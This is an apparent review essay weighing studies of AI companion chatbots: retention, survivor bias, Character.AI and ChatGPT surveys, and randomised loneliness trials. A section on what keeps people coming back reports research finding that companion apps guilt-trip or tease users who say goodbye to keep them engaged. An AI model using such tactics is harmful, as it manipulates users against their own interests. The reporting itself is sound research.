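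Several more recent papers make the same criticism of training in general. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current methods assume that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for wellbeing, adds that judgments from a single session favour agreement and validation even when a person would be better off hearing something uncomfortable. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes accounting for how people's judgments change once they have seen the results of a model's answer.

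Asking people again after a month would correct the mistake that the British trial measured, but it would still only measure how much they like the model. In that trial, people liked warm models better than cold ones all month without being any better off for it, so a developer who cares about wellbeing would have to measure it directly.

Using later behavior instead of later opinions can be worse. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI trained its mental health chatbot, Ash, on what users did later, including whether they came back within some number of days. In tests with simulated users, rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95% of the predicted gain in return visits from the company's full mixture of 26 signals. It also made users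 write shorter messages and disclose less. Their distress seemed to fall, but the researchers attribute this to users saying less about it.

Slingshot used the full mixture partly to prevent this, and a test with real users found that it increased both return visits and signs of therapeutic progress. But return visits are closer to wanting than to liking or benefit. If people can want a chatbot without liking it or benefiting from it, training on return visits could produce one that they keep going back to but enjoy less and less. Zhu and colleagues would have preferred to track symptoms of depression, but too few users answer questionnaires reliably, while the app records every return visit automatically.

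## How long people keep using AI companions

People in the British trial were paid to talk to the AI on a schedule. Outside a trial, someone who tires of a companion stops opening the app, so researchers have to observe voluntary use to find out whether engagement fades.

Study completion is a poor measure of how long people keep using an AI companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 85% of the 183 participants completed the 21-day trial. Of the 28 who dropped out, 12 were in the chatbot group and 16 were in the control group. If boredom with the companion had caused much of the dropout, the chatbot group should have lost more people, so most of the 28 probably left for other reasons, such as being tired of the surveys.

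A trial can measure voluntary use if it lets people do more than the required minimum. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants had to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day, could use it more, and earned $100 for finishing. Most used it for roughly the minimum time, while a few used it for much longer. Among the tenth of participants who used it longest, the most common setup was a voice with an engaging personality and no assigned topic.

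But the required minimum of five minutes a day hides any drop in interest below that level. The researchers also analysed only the 981 of 2,539 recruits who met requirements such as having at least 10 conversations, so the results leave out anyone who gave up early.

### Why average use can rise while people leave

Retention is the share of people who started using a product and still use it at a later date. It can move in the opposite direction from how much the remaining users use the product. Suppose 1,000 people download a companion app. Of these, 300 become attached to it and use it for 60 minutes a day, and 700 are casual users who spend 10 minutes a day on it. Some months later, 270 of the attached users and 140 of the casual ones remain, and each of them uses the app exactly as much as before:

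| | At the start | Some months later |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users | 300 | 270 |
| Casual users | 700 | 140 |
| Retention | 100% | 41% |
| Average minutes a day among current users | 25 | 43 |
| Total minutes a day | 25,000 | 17,600 |

Most people have left the app, total use has fallen by 30%, and nobody has increased their use. Yet the company could truthfully announce that its average user now spends 72% more time on the app. The average rose only because casual users were more likely to leave. Drawing conclusions about everyone from those who remain is an error called survivor bias.

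Survivor bias can even hide a decline in use. If the remaining attached users had cut down to 50 minutes a day and the casual ones to 8, the average would still have risen from 25 to about 36 minutes, even though everyone was using the app less.

The treatment effect on use avoids this problem. People who never got the app spend no time on it, so C(t) in the earlier formula is zero, and the effect is the average time among everyone who started, counting those who left as zero. In the first version of the example, that average falls from 25 minutes to 17.6, which is the retention rate times the average among current users (0.41 × 42.9).

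Surveys of current users can't show how long people keep using AI companions. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), about 44% of users had been using their companion for a few months, 35% for around a year and 8% for several years. These figures don't show how many people tried a companion and quit. The large share of recent users doesn't show that people quit quickly either, since a fast-growing app will have many recent users even if nobody quits.

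The companies that run companion apps could easily calculate retention, but the public figures come from vendors that sell products to app makers. RevenueCat reports how many paying subscribers stay with AI apps for a year, but it covers 3,519 apps of all kinds. Kapex's *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps* puts retention after 30 days at 5% to 15%, citing analyses that it doesn't identify. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, also write that many companion apps lose a lot of users in the long run, but they did not measure this themselves. It would not be surprising if most people left within weeks, as they do with many apps, but none of these sources is good enough to show this.

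### A year with Character.AI

The evidence is better for people who have already used a companion for a while. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends, partners or therapists. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 331 of those (75%) were still using Character.AI. The paper sometimes says the other 108 had left Character.AI and sometimes that they had given up chatbots, so some of them may have moved to a different app.

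The participants were already users when they joined the study, so their 75% retention rate over a year is less remarkable than it would be for a new app. To join, they had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. Half had used it for more than a year. These requirements excluded anyone who had tried it for a week and lost interest, so the study can't show whether most people leave early.

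The researchers asked seven questions to measure how intensively people used the chatbots, such as how much time they spent chatting per day, how many chatbots they felt comfortable telling private things, and whether chatting was part of their routine. People who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher on this scale in the first survey scored 0.43 SD higher a year later, after adjusting for their other answers. The corresponding figures were 0.49 for using chatbots for companionship and 0.14 for willingness to disclose personal things.

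The last figure is low partly because the researchers scored the 108 people who had stopped as zero on everything. Among those who continued, the figure was 0.37.

These coefficients show that heavy users tended to remain the heavier users, but they can't show whether use faded. If everyone had halved their use, the heaviest users would still have been the heaviest, and the coefficients would have been the same.

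All seven average scores were lower in the second survey, which suggests some fading, but at least part of the fall comes from a change in who answered. The averages compare everyone in the first survey with the smaller group in the second, and heavy users were less likely to return. Average daily use fell from 2.69 to 2.24, on a scale where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60 minutes. Average agreement with the statement "I feel out of touch when I haven't interacted with character chatbots" fell from 3.54 to 2.72 out of 7.

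More people did describe their relationship with the chatbots as involving companionship in the second survey. Both surveys asked for a few keywords about the relationship, and a language model sorted the answers. Among the 331 people who continued, 173 (52%) gave descriptions that involved companionship in the first survey and 217 (66%) in the second.

People also listed more kinds of use the second time, so some may have added companionship to an existing use without changing much else. The share who described a supportive companion barely rose, from 40.2% to 42.3%, and the share who described a romantic partner went from 3.3% to 3.6%. People who stay often seem to come to use the chatbots in a more personal way, but they don't seem to spend more and more time with them.

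More intensive use at the start also predicted more companionship and disclosure a year later. Whether companionship leads to more intensive use is less clear. People who chose companionship as their main purpose in the first survey used the chatbots more intensively a year later. But when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead, the link was close to zero (0.03).

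Character.AI may also have changed its chatbots during the year. Zhang and colleagues had no access to information about updates, so they couldn't tell whether new models had revived people's interest or driven some of them away.

### Who came back for the second survey

Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey, so retention could have been anywhere from 28%, if all 743 missing people had stopped using Character.AI, to 91%, if all of them had continued.

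The low response is less worrying than it looks. Most of the missing people had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them, and people may stop doing paid surveys for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the site, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the roughly 480 who remained, more than 90% took part.

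Still, those who returned had used chatbots less intensively, had lower wellbeing and were more often single than those who did not. Because light users were more likely to quit Character.AI, the 75% may be somewhat too low for the original group. But quitting could have made people less interested in answering questions about Character.AI, which would make the figure too high.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to account for people who did not return. They used each person's answers to the first survey and the number of tasks the person had completed on Prolific to estimate that person's chance of returning. The number of tasks is useful here because people who had completed many were much more likely to return, but it probably has little direct influence on how they use chatbots. They then used these estimates to adjust the main results for unmeasured traits that might affect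 both returning and chatbot use.

This works only if the assumptions about those traits are roughly correct. It also can't account for people who left Character.AI in their first month, since they were never in the study.

### Lasting use and wellbeing

Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept using chatbots intensively had slightly lower wellbeing, measured with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. Users who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher on intensity at the start scored 0.42 SD higher on it a year later. Each additional SD of intensity at that point was associated with 0.08 SD lower wellbeing, after adjusting for wellbeing in the first survey. Multiplying the two estimates gives an indirect link of about −0.03 SD between initial intensity and later wellbeing.

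The corresponding figures for companionship and disclosure were both −0.02 SD, which is tiny. The companionship result also depends on how companionship was measured. The −0.02 figure used people's own descriptions of the relationship. When the analysis instead used their ratings of companionship as a purpose, the figure was −0.01 and could easily be chance.

The researchers suspect that chatbots displace time with other people. In the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The resulting indirect link between chatbot use and wellbeing was about −0.02 SD for intensity, companionship and disclosure alike. Once the researchers accounted for time with others, the remaining links between chatbot use and wellbeing were not significant.

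This fits the displacement theory, but it also fits other explanations. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and talked to chatbots more. The researchers checked their findings by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The link to wellbeing stayed negative, but it was weaker the closer the simulated use was to the first survey. One would expect this if low wellbeing were driving people to chatbots, though recent use may also matter more than use a year earlier.

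The same group's *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. People who mainly used the chatbots for companionship had wellbeing 0.48 SD lower than other users, and the gap was larger among those who used them intensively or disclosed a lot. This link is much stronger than the one in the year-long study, but a one-time survey can't separate the effect of companionship from the reasons people seek it. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship.

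Intensive use went with higher wellbeing in that study (0.27), whereas over the year its link to wellbeing was slightly negative. The earlier analysis controls for companionship, while the later one controls for people's starting wellbeing. The intensity scale also includes an item on whether people are proud to tell others they use chatbots, and happy people may be more likely to agree with it. Because the sign of the relationship depends on the analysis, neither number is a good estimate of what heavy use does to people.

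A year-long survey in four countries also linked using chatbots for companionship to later loneliness (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

The *Nature Human Behaviour* study is more informative about how people come to use companions. According to Stanford HAI, just under 12% of the participants named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but slightly over half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. Users who come for entertainment can end up considering a chatbot a friend, and a study that recruited only people looking for companionship would miss them.

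### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months. This mode lets people talk to the model aloud. A language model checked each conversation for emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. To protect users' privacy, no human read the conversations.

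For each user and each cue, the researchers calculated the share of each day's conversations that contained the cue and fitted a straight line to see whether that share rose or fell over time. It stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group. Most of these heavy users showed a typical emotional cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half.

This analysis is sometimes the closest thing to a public record of how companion use develops, but it measures the share of conversations with emotional cues, not how much people used ChatGPT. Someone who went from ten conversations a day to one would have a flat line if that share stayed the same. The researchers also fitted lines only for people who used the voice mode on at least 14 days, about half the group, so the results leave out anyone who used it intensively for a week and then stopped.

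People entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode. For many of them this must have been an unusually busy day, so their use would probably have dropped afterwards through regression to the mean. If they were also unusually emotional that day, the cues would probably have dropped for the same reason. The voice mode had also only recently come out, so some of the downward slopes could be a real novelty effect. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

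The rise among a minority of users is just as hard to interpret. Some may have grown attached to ChatGPT, while others may have been going through a divorce or an illness. With thousands of users and 25 cues, some upward trends would also appear by chance.

### What keeps people coming back

People can keep using a companion long after the novelty wears off, and one possible reason is habit. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night in bed may eventually open the app because they are in bed, without deciding whether they feel like it.

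The Character.AI data give this some support. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start nearly doubled the odds of still using the app a year later. Since about three people stayed for every one who left, that would raise a typical user's chance of staying from 75% to around 86%. Neither using the chatbots mainly for companionship nor being willing to disclose personal things made a clear difference to whether people stayed. But the intensity scale covers attachment as well as routine, including whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared, so it can't separate the two.

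Attachment could keep people using a companion even when they enjoy the conversations less. In the British trial, participants' sadness at parting rose over the month, while the warm models lost some of their appeal.

Companies can also make it harder to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying it was leaving. Five of the apps used emotional appeals or other pressure in 37% of cases, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never pressured the user in 200 goodbyes.

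The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the difference in time was 82 seconds.

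In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the same hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change how much people expected to enjoy continuing, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In the first experiment, three quarters of the people whose further messages the researchers examined repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

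These experiments can't show whether such tactics keep people using an app for months, because each covered only one goodbye. A curiosity hook, which promises one more thing, may stop working once users learn that the thing is never very interesting. The tactics could also drive people away. In a further experiment, participants read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the companion begged the user to stay, and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. The curiosity hook, which had held people longest, did not raise the rating, so people didn't seem to mind it. None of the experiments measured what real users did the next day.

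The evidence is consistent with many people leaving early while a minority stays and comes to use companions in more personal ways. The claim that many leave early is mostly a guess, and the evidence about those who stay comes mainly from 331 people who had already used a companion for more than a month.

If the pattern is right, a four-week trial that assigns everyone a companion mixes people who might otherwise quit after a few days with people who might keep talking to one for years. It may overstate what a companion does for the typical person who downloads one, and it may miss much of the effect, good or bad, on long-term users.

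## Wellbeing in randomised trials, from one conversation to several weeks

Unlike the surveys of Character.AI users, randomised trials can show whether companions make people lonelier or lonely people keep using companions. Premise 4, that most studies of companions are short, is true of randomised trials. Nearly all those below lasted between 15 minutes and five weeks.

A short trial can overstate a benefit only if it finds one. Some of these trials found a benefit and others didn't, and much of the difference seems to come from what they measured.

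### Relief after a conversation and wellbeing over weeks

Researchers might measure momentary relief by asking people just after a conversation whether they feel left out right now, and lasting wellbeing by asking how often they have felt left out over the past few weeks.

Suppose a man rates his loneliness at 40 out of 100 every evening, talks to a companion for 15 minutes and then rates it at 34. The relief lasts two hours, and by the next evening he is back at 40. This happens every day for a month, and the relief never weakens. Averaged over 16 waking hours, his loneliness is only 6 × 2/16 = 0.75 points lower than it would have been. On the scale in the next few experiments, one standard deviation is about 28 points, so this is an effect of 0.03 SD, which almost no trial could detect. A researcher who asked him after each chat would find that the companion works, while one who asked him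 about his month would find no effect, even though both measurements were accurate.

### Fifteen minutes

The best-known evidence of momentary relief comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they recruited people online and had them spend 15 minutes with a GPT-3 chatbot called Jessie, with another participant, on YouTube, or alone with their thoughts. (A further group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human.) The table gives average loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100:

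| 15 minutes with | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by 11.7 points more than doing nothing, 3.7 points more than watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Over 40% of the 11.7-point difference came from the do-nothing group getting lonelier, perhaps because they had to sit for 15 minutes without phones, pets or other people.

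The researchers conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness and YouTube didn't, because only the chatbot group's drop in loneliness was statistically significant. That doesn't show that the two groups' drops differed, and the groups had just 54 and 37 people. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, though they got similar results when they ignored the question that most of these people had failed.

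A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, is more convincing. Everyone talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4, but the researchers gave it different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. With a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units, it rose by 0.5, which could be chance. All three groups got a chatbot, so the general novelty of talking to one can't explain much of the difference. (Fifteen minutes of unit conversion is admittedly not much of a novelty.)

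De Freitas and colleagues report a difference of 0.50 SD between the companion and the most limited chatbot. They divided by the standard deviation of the changes in loneliness, which vary less from person to person than loneliness itself. Dividing by the standard deviation of loneliness, as is usual, gives about 0.33 SD.

In a final experiment, 713 people answered the loneliness questions only once, after the conversation. The companion's users scored 11.3 points (0.40 SD) lower than users of the limited chatbot, so asking people the same questions twice doesn't fully explain the relief.

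None of this shows how people felt the next day, but Luettgau and colleagues followed people for longer in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their wellbeing had improved no more than that of a control group who had chatted casually about hobbies. People used the chatbot only once, so the trial can't show whether a companion's effect fades with use.

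### Seven days

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial, which is their paper's best test of whether the effect fades. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion that ran on GPT-4 and remembered things from earlier conversations. They rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. The control group only rated their loneliness, once a day. The main analysis covers the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

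Across the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, a drop of 5.9 points or about 0.20 SD. The drop was significant every day. It was largest on day 1 and then stayed about the same. A straight line fitted to all seven days shows the drop shrinking by 0.43 points a day, but without day 1 the figure is 0.11, which could easily be chance.

Comparing the chatbot users' ratings after each conversation with the control group's daily ratings gives a similar result. The chatbot users were significantly less lonely on days 1, 4, 6 and 7, so the difference had not disappeared by the end of the week. On days 2, 3 and 5 they were less lonely by 4.2, 3.2 and 4.2 points (0.11 to 0.14 SD), but chance could explain each of those differences.

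The large drop on day 1 may be a novelty effect that lasted one day. It may also have occurred because people tend to report more negative feelings the first time they are asked, and these participants gave their first rating before the first conversation. If that rating was a few points too high, the first conversation would look more helpful than the later ones even if all seven helped equally.

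The week's results also show that little of the relief lasted. If each conversation had permanently lowered loneliness by 5.9 points, seven would have lowered it by 41 points, further than the average person's score could fall. Chatbot users' loneliness fell by only about one point a day, so most of the relief from one conversation must have faded before the next. The chatbot probably didn't cause even this slow decline, because loneliness fell at least as fast in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions as caring.

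More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because a session took about 20 minutes instead of one or two. Including the dropouts gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that a week is too short to detect an effect that fades slowly.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia measured both momentary relief and lasting loneliness in the same people. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another first-semester student, or writing a brief journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be supportive, using principles from relationship science.

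Students felt less negative right after texting the chatbot Sam, as did those who texted a person. After two weeks, though, Sam's users were just as lonely as the students who had written one sentence a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the students who texted another student were about 9% less lonely than at the start.

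As in the imaginary man's month, participants in this trial felt relief, but it didn't add up to a detectable change on the loneliness scale.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) adds that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that a student who texts another new student for two weeks has met someone at the same university, and the two could go for a coffee. The human pairs also had an advantage because they had met briefly before they began to text.

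### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the 21-day trial mentioned earlier for its low dropout, compared the companion app Replika with word games such as Wordle. Participants used one or the other for at least 10 minutes a day, and 155 finished. They filled in a 20-question loneliness scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

Because the control group played word games, this is a stricter test than one whose control group does nothing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* points out that both activities offered something new every day and had game-like features and rewards. Any benefit that a pleasant new daily habit would bring should therefore appear in both groups and cancel out when they are compared.

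Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health at any point. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.3 SD, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in the seven-day study.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 on day 7 and word-game players 1.46. The gap was nearly as large on day 14, but by day 21 there was no significant difference. If the effect is real, a two-week trial would have been misleading, because it would have reported a difference that was gone a week later.

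It's not clear that the effect was good, though. The researchers asked participants whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now". They interpret the effect as a greater desire to connect with other people, but a lonely person would also say yes to those questions.

The trial also shows why asking users whether a companion has helped isn't enough. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had been good for their relationships (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71), but their scores on the social health scale were not significantly related to how humanlike they found it.

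Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Forty of the word-game players had kept playing after the trial, but only 14 of the Replika users had kept using the app, and six were still using it. The Replika users hadn't chosen a companion app themselves, so they may have quit sooner than ordinary users would. Still, after three weeks of daily conversation, most of them had no strong wish to continue.

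### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the wellbeing results of the 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each participant to discuss anything they liked, a personal question each day, or an impersonal question each day.

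Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent with others. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it, and something else may have caused these changes. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

The differences between the versions were also tiny, at around 0.05 SD or less. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. The analysis adjusts for how long people used the chatbot each day. People talked for longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes) than by text (4.4 minutes), so the adjustment may remove part of the voice's effect, and the comparison is no longer purely between randomised groups.

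More attention went to the finding that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. People chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this comparison wasn't randomised. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in week 2 might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

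### Four weeks of personal conversations

The largest trial had the most discouraging results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Compared with this control group, the people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed, and ate more dinners alone.

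*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that many of its 12,365 participants enjoyed the chats, and that the treatment group rated them as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. Enjoyment and wellbeing therefore moved in opposite directions in a randomised comparison.

The harm may be very small, because in a trial this large even a slight rise in loneliness can be statistically significant. According to the trial's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), even 8,000 people would have been enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 SD, which is less than a third of what psychologists call a small effect and too little for most people to notice in themselves.

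The trial measured the effect of being *asked* to talk to AI every day, whether or not people did. Some of the treatment group surely skipped days, and the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), allowed the control group to keep using AI as usual. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of having daily conversations rather than none.

The control group had no similar daily task, so it is hard to tell whether the AI caused the harm. Before the trial, the researchers had predicted that people might dwell on their problems, or might talk to the AI instead of to friends and family. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second prediction. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that people became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks, which would also fit. But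 if people mainly dwelt on their problems, keeping a diary might have had the same effect.

Two of the other trials offer some evidence that the topic matters. In the British trial, people who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. In the ChatGPT trial, people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier. The comparison groups in both trials also talked to an AI, so talking to an AI can't by itself explain the difference.

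### Do longer trials find smaller benefits?

Ordered by how long people used the chatbot, the results look like a fading effect:

| Trial | Length of use | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, first experiment | 15 minutes | 296 | A person, YouTube or nothing | Loneliness fell by 7 points out of 100 just after the chat |
| De Freitas and colleagues, larger experiment | 15 minutes | 1,381 | Less caring chatbots | Loneliness fell by 9 points just after the chat |
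| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | 2,302 | A chat about hobbies | No extra wellbeing after 2–3 weeks |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 7 days | 676 | Daily questions only | Loneliness fell by 6 points just after each chat |
| Li and colleagues | 14 days | 296 | A fellow student or a journal | Better mood just after a chat, no drop in loneliness |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 21 days | 155 | Word games | No significant effect on loneliness |
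| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | 981 | Other versions of ChatGPT | Tiny differences in loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | 12,365 | Life as usual | Loneliness rose |

Almost everything else about the trials changes along with their length, so they don't establish that companions help for about a week, stop helping after two or three weeks and do harm after four.

The most important difference between the short and long trials is probably how they measured loneliness. All the drops in loneliness in the table come from questions that people answered minutes after a conversation, while the trials of two weeks or more mostly measured loneliness in general. The imaginary man's companion would produce the same pattern, even though it gives him six points of relief on both the first day and the thirtieth. A 15-minute trial would show a clear benefit, and a four-week trial would show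 none. This pattern appeared in Li's trial, where the same students felt better after texting the chatbot but were no less lonely after two weeks. Luettgau's participants used the chatbot only once, but their result still resembles those of the longer trials.

The comparison groups differ just as much. In the first 15-minute experiment, the chatbot's effect was 11.7 points when compared with doing nothing, but about zero when compared with talking to a stranger. The word games in the three-week trial were harder to beat than the daily questionnaire in the seven-day trial, which alone could explain why only the seven-day trial found an effect.

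The products also varied, from a GPT-3 chatbot in 2023 to whichever AI the French participants preferred in early 2026. The French trial had the newest models and the worst result, so a lack of capability is unlikely to explain that result. But the French participants mostly had general assistants to choose from, while De Freitas and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to be caring and friendly. Their results show that such instructions make a big difference, at least over a 15-minute period.

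Finally, the trials recruited different people. The students in Li's trial reported fairly low loneliness at the start, which left little room for it to fall. A companion might not help them but still help people who have nobody to talk to.

Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that Chinese students with severe loneliness who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than those who got standard psychological support. If longer use made the benefit disappear, this study should have found the smallest benefit. How much weight the result deserves depends on how the students ended up in each group, since those who were keener to get better may also have been keener to try Replika.

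### What repeated measurements show

Measuring people repeatedly within one trial is a better test of whether an effect fades, but few trials did this for loneliness. The French trial surveyed people only at the beginning and the end, so it can't show when they became lonelier or whether they felt better at first. The students in Li's trial answered short surveys every day, but filled in the main loneliness scale only before the trial and on day 15.

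The seven-day trial measured loneliness every day and found that relief was strongest on the first day and steady afterwards. In the British trial, people were in a better mood after talking to warm models than to cold ones, but the difference shrank over 20 sessions. These results don't necessarily conflict. Relief could hold steady for six days and still decline slowly over a month, and the British result concerns the benefit of warmth, not of having a companion at all.

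There is less evidence on lasting wellbeing. The Replika trial measured loneliness four times and found no significant benefit at any point, so there was no measured benefit that could fade. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also describes a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025), which surveyed 149 people every week. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least 10 minutes a day, while the rest used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and reported increasing enjoyment of time with other people over the five weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the French participants' extra dinners alone, though people can enjoy company more without spending more time in it.

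The Chinese study is the only one here with measurements over several months, and the benefit was still there at five months. In a 2026 trial of a wellbeing app at several universities, the app's social benefits grew over time. This makes sense if an app gets people to do things that help gradually. Someone who starts to call an old friend every Sunday won't be much less lonely after the first call, but may be after the sixth. A companion that encouraged such calls could also have a growing effect, which a one-week trial would understate. A companion that people talked to instead of calling the friend could look just as good after a week but much worse after a year.

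## Costs that may appear only after long use

The warning from gamification is mostly that benefits fade, but a short study can also miss harm that builds up. The closest example from gamification is Hanus and Fox's course, where the game seemed to have no effect at first and to do harm later. Companions can cause harm to build up in more ways, because they can affect a person's friendships.

Suppose a companion makes people 0.10 SD less lonely from the first week, and this benefit never fades. But its users also see their friends a little less, which adds 0.01 SD of loneliness every week. After four weeks they are 0.06 SD less lonely than they would have been without it. After ten weeks the benefit and the harm cancel out, and after six months they are 0.16 SD lonelier. The harm after four weeks is only 0.04 SD. Even if researchers could measure it separately from the benefit, they would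 need about 10,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

### How harm could build up

Most obviously, companions can take up time people would otherwise spend with others. Missing one evening with friends does little damage, but someone who misses most such evenings for six months may stop getting invitations.

People could also come to rely on a companion. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher who studied nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika, says in Scientific American that because users can have their feelings validated 24 hours a day, there is "an incredible risk of dependency". Someone who turns to a chatbot whenever they are upset gets less practice at calming down alone or asking a friend for help.

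Finally, a companion could change what people expect from human conversation. A chatbot never gets tired or interrupts with its own problems, and after months of talking to one, a friend who does both may seem like a bad listener. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Talayeh Aledavood says a companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". This could happen even to people who see their friends as often as before, so a study that measured only time with others would miss it.

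### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the survey mentioned earlier, provides some of the best-known evidence that companions make people lonelier. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for example for companionship or advice about life decisions. According to Hedrih, between 26% and 30% had done so at each survey.

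Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader scale of social connection. People who felt more isolated or less connected tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who used chatbots more also went on to feel more isolated, but their scores on the broader scale did not fall significantly.

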